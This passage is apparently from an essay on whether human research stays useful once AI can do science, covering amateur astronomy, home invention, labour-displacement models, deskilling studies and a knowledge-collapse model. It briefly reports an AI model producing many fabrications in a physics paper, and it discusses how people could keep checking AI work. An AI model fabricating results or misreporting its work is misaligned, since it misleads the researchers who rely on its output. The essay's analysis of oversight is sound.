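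Amateurs also help to find planets. NASA's TESS satellite looks for stars that dim slightly when a planet passes in front of them. Each of its pixels covers a patch of sky as wide as a small coin seen from 200 metres away, so light from several stars can fall on one pixel. The dimming may instead come from a neighbouring pair of stars that eclipse each other. *The Space-Based Time-Domain Revolution in Astrophysics* (2025) explains that amateurs with ground-based telescopes help to rule this out. Volunteers searching data from an earlier mission also helped to discover a system of five planets.

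Other amateurs photograph a single patch of sky, sometimes for more than 100 hours in total. *The galactic tooth-fairy and a cosmic bullet* (2023) reports that these long exposures have revealed objects too faint for the large sky surveys. A survey telescope that saw 10 square degrees at once and observed for 2,000 hours a year would need about 200 years to expose every part of the sky for 100 hours. Greater intelligence wouldn't shorten this time, but more telescopes would, and the result would be the same whether a person or an AI system pointed them.

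An AI system could therefore do all of this if it had the telescopes, but amateurs buy their own and work for free. In the earlier comparisons under equal resources, human scientists used money, laboratories or working hours that could have supported other research. A hobbyist who gave up astronomy would probably spend her money on something else, not on telescopes for an AI system. So her measurements add to useful knowledge even if AI could have made them more cheaply, as long as they are worth more than it costs to check and store them.

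But AI needs no telescope to search existing data. In *The contribution of the modern amateur astronomer to the science of astronomy*, Romanov (2022) lists the variable stars, supernovae and other objects he discovered in public images and catalogues as a self-taught amateur. An AI system that could recognise such objects could search the same catalogues in far less time, which would leave him little to find.

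In Galaxy Zoo, online volunteers sorted pictures of galaxies by shape. Some noticed things they hadn't been asked to look for, and so became the first to identify two new classes of object, according to *Citizen Science in European Research Infrastructures* (2024). One class, the "green peas", is a kind of small galaxy. According to the same review, machines will probably take over the easiest pictures so that people can concentrate on the hard ones.

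In more recent projects, people still seemed able to help with the hard pictures. In *Radio Galaxy Zoo EMU* (2025), more than 2,500 volunteers made 97,000 classifications of objects that emit radio waves. In early results, volunteers and AI together identified complicated shapes better than automated methods alone. But projects like this also use the volunteers' answers to train AI, so their good work may leave less for people to do in the next round.

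*Finding radio transients with anomaly detection and active learning* (2024) compared volunteers with programs that search for unusual objects, in this case radio sources that appear, vanish or change. Most of the volunteers spotted some sources that the programs had scored low. However, the comparison favours people, because volunteers had found every object that the study counted as a real discovery. A program would have got no credit for noticing something they had all missed.

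*Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research* (2026), a workshop report, still predicts that people will make sense of anomalies that machines miss, because people know more about the world. That argument was strong when the machines were programs trained on one kind of image, but it is weaker for AI systems that have also read most of what astronomers have published.

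### Inventors at home

Far more people invent things at home than study the stars. Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, has spent decades studying people who develop or improve products for their own use. In *Household innovation*, Jeroen de Jong and von Hippel define household innovation as something functionally new that consumers develop in their free time without payment. A cook with one hand who builds a board that holds vegetables still would count. Slides by von Hippel for the National Academies give results from surveys in several countries:

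| Country | Share of people who innovate | Number of people | Their spending compared with firms' R&D on consumer products |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 6.1% | 2.9 million | 140% |
| US | 5.2% | 11.7 million | 33% |
| Japan | 3.7% | 3.9 million | 13% |

The share is much higher among enthusiasts. *Democratizing Innovation* (von Hippel, 2005) cites surveys in which 19% of mountain bikers and 38% of members of extreme-sports clubs had developed equipment for themselves. *Household Innovation and R&D* (Sichel and von Hippel, 2021) estimates that in 2017 US households invested an amount in research and development equal to more than 11% of what private businesses funded.

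These figures are evidence that people invent without pay, but they don't measure how much useful knowledge those people produce. Spending is only a rough guide to that. Javier Miranda and Nikolas Zolas also warn that household surveys have small samples. Von Hippel himself thinks most of these innovations are probably minor, though he adds that most innovations from any source are. Many may also help only their inventors, who have little reason to tell anyone else once they have solved their own problems.

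AI could do most of the designing. The cook would only have to describe what goes wrong when she chops an onion, then try out the board. People would still notice the need and test the result, but they could do that in either society, so home invention gives the mixed society little advantage unless the AI-only society stops people from inventing things at home.

### Keeping skills alive

Hobbyists may also preserve skills that society needs later. The weavers' guilds exist partly for this purpose, and some members also do research. Mann describes Susan Foulkes, who became interested in patterned woven bands on a trip to Peru and then studied them in Scandinavia, Germany, the Netherlands and Russia. She publishes what she learns in the guilds' journal. Some of this work, such as learning how Sámi weavers made a belt, might never have attracted a research grant.

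The value of such skills to science depends on which ones hobbyists keep up. If AI failed, amateur astronomers could still measure a star, and amateur mathematicians could still check a short proof. Hobbyists would be less help with a new virus, since few people can study dangerous viruses at home. Hobbyists keep up the skills they enjoy and can afford to practise, but the skills society most needs may be both unpleasant and expensive to practise.

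### Paying for a human maker

Some shoppers pay more for handwoven cloth because a human made it, much as sports fans pay to watch human athletes. Shoppers usually can't tell whether cloth is handwoven, so sellers rely on certification marks such as Harris Tweed's orb-shaped stamp and India's Handloom Mark.

Science could have such a mark too. Donors might pay for proofs that people found without AI, as patrons pay for live music. This would be supplementary work in Restrepo's sense, because people could value it but it wouldn't hold back growth. Information Matters' *In Defense of Human-Led Science* (2026) argues that doing science isn't the same as producing it. One of its examples is an experienced reviewer who encourages a struggling student while steering her towards a better approach. The student might benefit from that encouragement even if AI produced every result.

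To tell this kind of value from usefulness, one can ask what would change if people learned that a machine had done the work. A man who found out that a power loom wove the cloth of his Harris Tweed jacket would want some of his money back, because he had paid extra for a human maker. The jacket would still be as warm as before. Nobody would want a refund on a vaccine because a machine made it. A theorem that people prize only because a human proved it is valuable in the same way as handwoven cloth, and adds no useful knowledge if AI has already proved it.

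Knowledge about people themselves is a small exception. A sprinter's record shows how fast a human body can run, and physiologists may learn something from how she trained. Similarly, psychologists could learn how people reason by watching mathematicians work without AI.

Funding human science for its own sake could also produce useful knowledge as a by-product, though how much would depend on what the scientists chose to do. A club that measured unstable stars every clear night would add new observations each time, but a club that proved known theorems again would mostly provide enjoyment for its members.

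## What happens to knowledge if AI displaces human researchers?

The research skills that hobbyists can't keep up survive because research is a paid job, so they could disappear if AI takes the jobs. The most pessimistic version of this scenario has five steps:

| Step | Effect on useful knowledge |
|---|---|
| AI becomes cheaper than junior researchers | Probably increases it, because research costs less |
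| Laboratories hire fewer juniors | None, if AI does their work equally well |
| Fewer people become experienced researchers | Reduces it if research still needs them |
| The remaining researchers lose skills | Reduces it if they have to work without AI or correct its mistakes |
| People can't check AI's work, redirect it or carry on without it | Could reduce it enormously if AI fails or pursues the wrong aims |

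Falling employment immediately hurts the people who lose their jobs or never get one. It reduces useful knowledge only if research still needs those people or will need them later.

### Is AI cheaper than a junior researcher?

For some kinds of research, AI is already cheaper than human researchers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports on agents that chose their own problems in fields such as mathematical optimisation, with no scientific ideas from people. They ran on one machine, with subscriptions costing $800 a month, and produced material for 45 papers within weeks. The human researchers think most of it is solid work of ordinary importance, but they have checked only part of it. At pay-as-you-go prices, the agents would have cost over $15,000, which would pay a junior researcher for only a few months.

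*The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026), a report for the journal Science, describes how the physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude to produce a publishable paper in two weeks. Schwartz said this would normally take a year, and compared the model to a second-year graduate student. But he had to supervise it closely to catch its many fabrications. The astrophysicist Cecilia Garraffo asked the best public models of the time to solve the equations of an alternative theory of gravity for a rotating black hole, and they failed. Garraffo, who had worked on such theories herself, noticed that Claude's impressive-looking paper only restated existing ideas.

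OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). This figure doesn't show how many people AI has replaced, since the agents may be doing work the company would never have hired anyone to do.

### Daley's model of research labour

Mark Daley, of Western University in Canada, has modelled how quickly laboratories might replace people with AI. *AI-Accelerated Research and University Labor* (Daley, 2025) assumes that laboratories divide their money between people and AI to get as many publications, citations and grants as possible, and that AI's research capability doubles every 16 months. In a Western University essay, *Research and the commodification of intelligence*, Daley calls the model a thought experiment rather than a forecast.

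The speed depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between people and AI. If σ is above 1, human involvement halves every

16/(σ − 1) months.

This follows from a standard formula for a constant elasticity of substitution. When a dollar of AI buys twice as much research and people's pay stays the same, the ratio of spending on people to spending on AI is multiplied by 2^−(σ−1). The table shows what happens over four years. The last column assumes that people start with 90% of the budget.

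| σ | Ratio of human to AI spending | Ratio after four years, compared with the start | People's share of the budget after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Doubles every 32 months | 2.8 times as high | 96% |
| 1 | Stays the same | The same | 90% |
| 1.5 | Halves every 32 months | 35% | 76% |
| 2 | Halves every 16 months | One eighth | 53% |
| 3 | Halves every 8 months | One sixty-fourth | 12% |

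Daley writes that human research labour itself would halve every year or two. With a fixed budget, it would fall that fast only once AI takes nearly all the money, and more slowly until then. With σ = 2, spending on people falls by about two-fifths in four years, even though its ratio to AI spending falls by seven-eighths.

The decline stops at a floor, because somebody has to oversee the AI and do physical work. Suppose 16 people work in a laboratory that already spends nearly everything on AI, and σ is 2. Without a floor, there would be eight people after 16 months, four after 32 and two after 48. If the rules require three people to oversee the AI and the laboratory needs two more to look after animals, the number stops falling at five, after about 27 months. From then on, all extra money goes to AI. If robots learn to look after the animals, the floor drops to three. The floor could also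 rise if every project needs its own overseer, because ten times as many projects would then need ten times as many overseers.

The result depends just as heavily on the 16-month doubling. With σ = 2, a doubling time of eight months would leave 1.6% of the ratio after four years, and 32 months would leave 35%. If AI stopped improving, the ratio would stop falling. Daley thinks 16 months is probably very conservative, but he measures capability as "effective IQ", and doubling an IQ has no clear meaning. The calculation depends on how much research a dollar of AI buys. If AI's price also halved every 16 months, that amount would quadruple in the same period, and the ratio would fall twice as fast.

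σ is also unlikely to stay constant. It was one half in the example from Benjamin Jones's model, where people did tasks that AI couldn't, and cheaper AI raised people's share of the budget. As AI learns those tasks, σ rises. Starting a model with σ at 2 or 3 means assuming that AI has already learned them.

In Daley's model, displacement doesn't necessarily reduce useful knowledge. Laboratories switch to AI because it gets them more publications, citations and grants for their money, so if these measures are a good guide to useful knowledge, society ends up with more of it. If AI is better at writing papers than at finding things out, laboratories will replace people too early. Competition for grants makes this worse, because grants go to laboratories that have already won some, and those laboratories can buy the most AI.

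### Could cheaper research create jobs?

When steam engines began to use coal more efficiently, Britain burned more coal, because cheaper power made new uses worthwhile. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* suggests that cheaper research could likewise increase the demand for researchers, because many more questions would be worth asking and many more results worth applying.

Johan Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University, has a model in which this happens for a while. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, assumes that a laboratory does more research as research gets cheaper. The number of people it employs is the amount of research multiplied by the share of tasks they still do. Suppose AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs, and doubling the work raises the value of a laboratory's output by 52%. A laboratory that starts with ten people besides its leader then changes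 as follows:

| Share of tasks AI does | People employed if the laboratory expands | People employed on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 22 | 9 |
| 90% | 64 | 5 |
| 99% | 25 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Employment peaks when AI does about 93% of the tasks, so it never falls if people always have to do more than about 7%. That would benefit experimental scientists, provided robots don't take over their work, as power looms eventually took over the work of hand-loom weavers.

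However, the laboratory needs 12 times its original budget to employ those 64 people. With a fixed budget, employment falls from the start. Cheaper research therefore creates jobs only if funders buy much more of it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) warns that policymakers may instead cut research budgets if academics show that AI can do much of their work, even though AI also gives researchers new work, such as checking its output.

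Fourie expects the first peaks in algebra, number theory and theoretical computer science, which need almost no physical work. His central estimate for these peaks is mid-2028, if laboratories eventually adopt AI fully. If they adopt it for between 80% and 100% of the tasks it could do, the chance of any peak is only about 50%. He followed 2,279 lead researchers through December 2025 and detected no effect of AI on the size of their teams. But only 20% of quantitative social scientists in an early 2026 survey regularly used coding agents, so an effect would barely have had time to appear.

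### Research jobs and morale so far

Some newer evidence comes from economics, where authors thank their research assistants in print. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, examined working papers up to October 2026. In series published by universities, central banks and other institutions, the share of papers crediting an assistant has stayed between 27% and 32% since 2022, while the share disclosing AI use has risen from zero to about one in six. Papers that didn't disclose AI use named 0.83 assistants on average, and those that did named 0.55 more than other papers by the same economist.

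So AI hasn't made economists stop using assistants, but it may not be the reason they thank more of them in their papers, since an economist may use both AI and extra assistants on her most ambitious projects. An acknowledgment also doesn't show how many hours an assistant worked, or whether the assistant built a dataset or only checked a program that AI had written. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models AI as both replacing such assistants and making them more productive, so in theory demand for them could rise or fall.

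Young workers outside research have done worse. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study that found a relative fall of about 16% in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to language models, while employment grew by more than 8% among people aged 35 to 49 in those occupations. Another study, of 62 million workers, found that firms adopting generative AI employed fewer juniors, mainly because they hired fewer. Neither study was an experiment, and a third, which Fourie cites, found only small average effects on the labour market.

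Daley predicts that research posts will fall to the minimum that oversight rules require, while teaching posts remain, so doctoral programmes would mainly train people to teach undergraduates. In September 2025 a guest speaker at New York University told an audience of mostly graduate students that nobody needed graduate students any more. As he talked, he ran Denario, a system of AI agents for research, which generated whole papers on the screen behind him. One of the students told Sokol that even the best of these papers didn't look very useful.

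Sokol found astrophysicists deeply worried about the future of their field. Their work is mostly data analysis and mathematics, which AI does well, and it has few practical applications that would justify putting progress above everything else. David Hogg, a computational astrophysicist, said many people thought it was already too late to intervene. Others were enthusiastic, and one group was planning several papers based on a problem that they had failed to solve for years and ChatGPT had solved in minutes. These views come from interviews rather than a survey. American astronomers also face funding cuts and threats to foreign students' visas, so a fall in doctoral places there wouldn't by itself show that AI was the cause.

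Low morale could reduce useful knowledge before AI replaces anyone. A student starting a six-year doctorate has to guess what scientists will do when she finishes. If many students stay away because they expect AI to do everything, but experiments still require people, there will be too few experimentalists.

### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

The best-known evidence of deskilling, where people lose a skill because a machine does the task for them, comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to find precancerous growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients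 before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in workload or patient mix could explain part of the fall.

In a randomised trial, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those who had used AI scored 50% on average in a quiz afterwards, and the others scored 67%. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes an essay-writing experiment in which most people who wrote with a language model couldn't quote from their own essays. Kallel and El Louadi consider the experiment weak evidence because it was small and short.

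Doctors can get worse at working without AI while results overall stay the same or improve. If AI is unavailable in 5% of colonoscopies and doctors' detection rate in those falls by six percentage points, they miss growths in 0.3 more patients per 100 overall. AI makes up for this if it raises detection by 0.32 points in the other 95%. Deskilling does more harm when people are supposed to correct the AI, because a doctor who has become worse at spotting growths is also less likely to notice one that the AI missed.

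AI can also teach skills, depending on how people use it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of GPT-4 on nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. In a later exam without AI, students who had practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised without one. The other version, which gave hints instead of answers, largely avoided this harm. AI may also help preserve knowledge. An astrophysicist whom Sokol met had used Claude to draft a general relativity textbook with exercises in about two hours, and was testing whether AI could make a dictionary of Osage, a Native American language.

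Better teaching won't help if nobody offers training. Graduate students usually learn by doing the simpler parts of a senior researcher's project. Fourie cites a model by Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo in which this arrangement lasts only while the student's help is worth more than the supervision it requires. Suppose supervising a student takes a professor five hours a week and saves her ten. If AI lets her do the student's tasks in two hours, supervising takes three hours more than it saves.

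Training can also get worse while the number of junior jobs stays the same. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices pick up unwritten skills by working beside experts. Automating entry-level work raises output immediately, but growth can slow if fewer novices then work with the best experts. Technology that lets more novices learn from the best experts can speed up growth.

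### The knowledge-collapse model

Even good AI advice could shrink a society's knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, divide knowledge into general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. In their model, knowing the symptoms is useless without knowing how the disease works. A doctor who thinks through a hard case learns about her patient and adds a little to general medical knowledge. But her reward comes from treating the patient, so she ignores that contribution when deciding how much effort to put in.

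If AI gives a doctor good advice about a patient, she has less reason to think the case through. Her patient does at least as well, but she adds less to general medical knowledge. That knowledge also goes out of date as diseases and treatments change. When there is less of it, thinking a case through achieves less, so doctors make even less effort.

Let X be the precision of general knowledge, which is higher when people are less uncertain. If people's effort adds E in each period and Σ² measures how much the world changes, then

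next period's X = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(X + E)].

Suppose X is 1 and Σ² is 0.25. People have to add a third of a unit each period to keep X at 1. If AI's advice leads them to add only 0.2, X falls to 0.92.

Whether knowledge collapses completely depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. A 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by 10% if the elasticity of effort is 1, and by 34% if it is 4. If the elasticity is above 4, general knowledge can fall to zero, and it certainly will if AI's advice is accurate enough.

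To see why 4 is the threshold, suppose there is little general knowledge left and half of it disappears. Maintaining the rest takes only a quarter as much effort. With an elasticity of 2, people put in half as much effort, which is more than enough. With an elasticity of 6, they put in an eighth as much, so knowledge keeps falling. Below 4 there is no such trap, although more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge. Whether the elasticity is above or below 4, more accurate advice makes people better off up to a point and worse off beyond it.

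Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured this elasticity. They expect it to be low among doctors and engineers, who have licences and reputations to protect, and higher where nobody monitors effort. They also discuss a study of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. The number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. That fits the model, but programmers may have moved their discussions somewhere private. AI has also become much better at programming since then, whereas in the model its advice should eventually get worse as public knowledge shrinks.

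In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so older people in it can't pass on what they know. Adding them might make knowledge more stable, but in Ide's model, which includes generations, automation can still slow the passing on of skills.

### When AI produces new knowledge

The basic knowledge-collapse model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version in which AI's discoveries add to what people contribute. General knowledge then can't fall to zero, but better AI advice still reduces it if the amount AI discovers stays the same, because people contribute less.

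In the numerical example, if people add nothing, AI that adds a third of a unit each period keeps general knowledge, X, at 1. If AI adds a full unit, X settles at 1.56, which is higher than before people stopped contributing. The outcome depends on whether AI's discoveries grow faster than people's contribution shrinks. Acemoglu and colleagues hold AI's discoveries constant while its advice improves, but progress in AI could easily improve both. Kallel and El Louadi let AI's contribution grow with its accuracy and find that general knowledge can then rise.

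Acemoglu and colleagues think AI can best replace human effort where a computer can check the results, as in games and mathematical proofs. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 make a collapse of knowledge in mathematics look very unlikely. A collapse is more plausible in, say, the care of patients with a rare disease, if doctors stop writing up unusual cases and no AI system collects the information instead.

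The knowledge-collapse model is therefore a stronger warning about a society where AI only gives advice than about one where AI does research. If AI did all the research, it would run experiments and study patients, and its findings would replace much of what people used to contribute. General knowledge could keep growing while fewer and fewer people understood it.

### Could people still check AI or carry on without it?

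Expertise would take decades to disappear even if all hiring stopped. If careers last 30 years and researchers' ages are evenly spread, two-thirds of today's researchers would still be working after ten years and a third after twenty. A society would have time to resume hiring, but new experts take many years to train, and after thirty years no working scientist would be left to teach them.

Written records wouldn't be enough to restart science. *Automating science* (2026) argues that much scientific knowledge exists only in practising scientists. Nobody learns chemistry from books alone, and if every chemist died, the books would become unintelligible. AI systems with robots could keep much of this practical knowledge and teach it, but only as long as they kept running.

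The essay also argues that today's experts could inspect how engineers built a machine that did all of science, but if those experts had no successors, later generations would have nobody independent to vouch for it.

Even many scientists couldn't check everything, though. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* estimates that one person would need more than seven months to check a few weeks of its agents' output. Other agents found all the known errors, some of them major, before any person had read the work. But no person independently reviewed it, so human reviewers might have caught other mistakes.

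Redirecting AI takes less expertise, because voters can set its priorities. But they need a way to tell whether they got the research they asked for, and a few independent experts could help them check.

### Proposed remedies and their costs

The most drastic remedy comes from the knowledge-collapse model. The MIT Stone Center summarises it as a moratorium on agentic AI until public knowledge has recovered, then a permanent cap on the accuracy of AI's advice. People would get worse advice in the meantime, which in medicine could lead to deaths. Kallel and El Louadi also doubt that the plan is feasible, because no company wants to make its product worse and countries would have to agree on how to measure accuracy. Regulators would need to know the elasticity of effort to set the cap, and a cap that also restricted AI's research could reduce the knowledge it was meant to protect.

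Sharing what people learn is a remedy with much smaller drawbacks. In the same model, pooling human knowledge better always makes people better off and makes collapse less likely. For example, hospitals could pay doctors to write up unusual cases with help from AI. This would take some of the doctors' time, but it would be useful even without the danger of a collapse.

Under protected training, funders would pay junior researchers to learn even when AI could do their work for less. A funder could pay for the three hours a week the professor spends supervising, and judge students by what they can do without AI rather than by how many papers they publish. That money could otherwise fund more research, so it makes sense to protect training first in fields where losing expertise would be most dangerous, such as infectious disease. Experienced people need practice too. Doctors would keep their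 skills if they examined some patients without AI, but those patients might get worse care. Practising on recordings would avoid that risk.

Daley suggests using the law to raise the minimum amount of human oversight. This would keep more people in research but also slow research down, and would achieve little if the overseers approved work they hadn't read. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* calls a responsible person who can't check a claim "a signature rather than a safeguard", and proposes checking samples of AI's work and publishing the error rates.

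Checking a random sample of findings takes far fewer people than checking them all. If AI produces 10,000 findings a year and people check 300 of them at random without finding a mistake, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the findings are wrong. At three days per finding, this takes about four full-time people. The checkers have to be skilled enough to recognise mistakes, so a society that wanted such checks in thirty years would have to keep training scientists until then.
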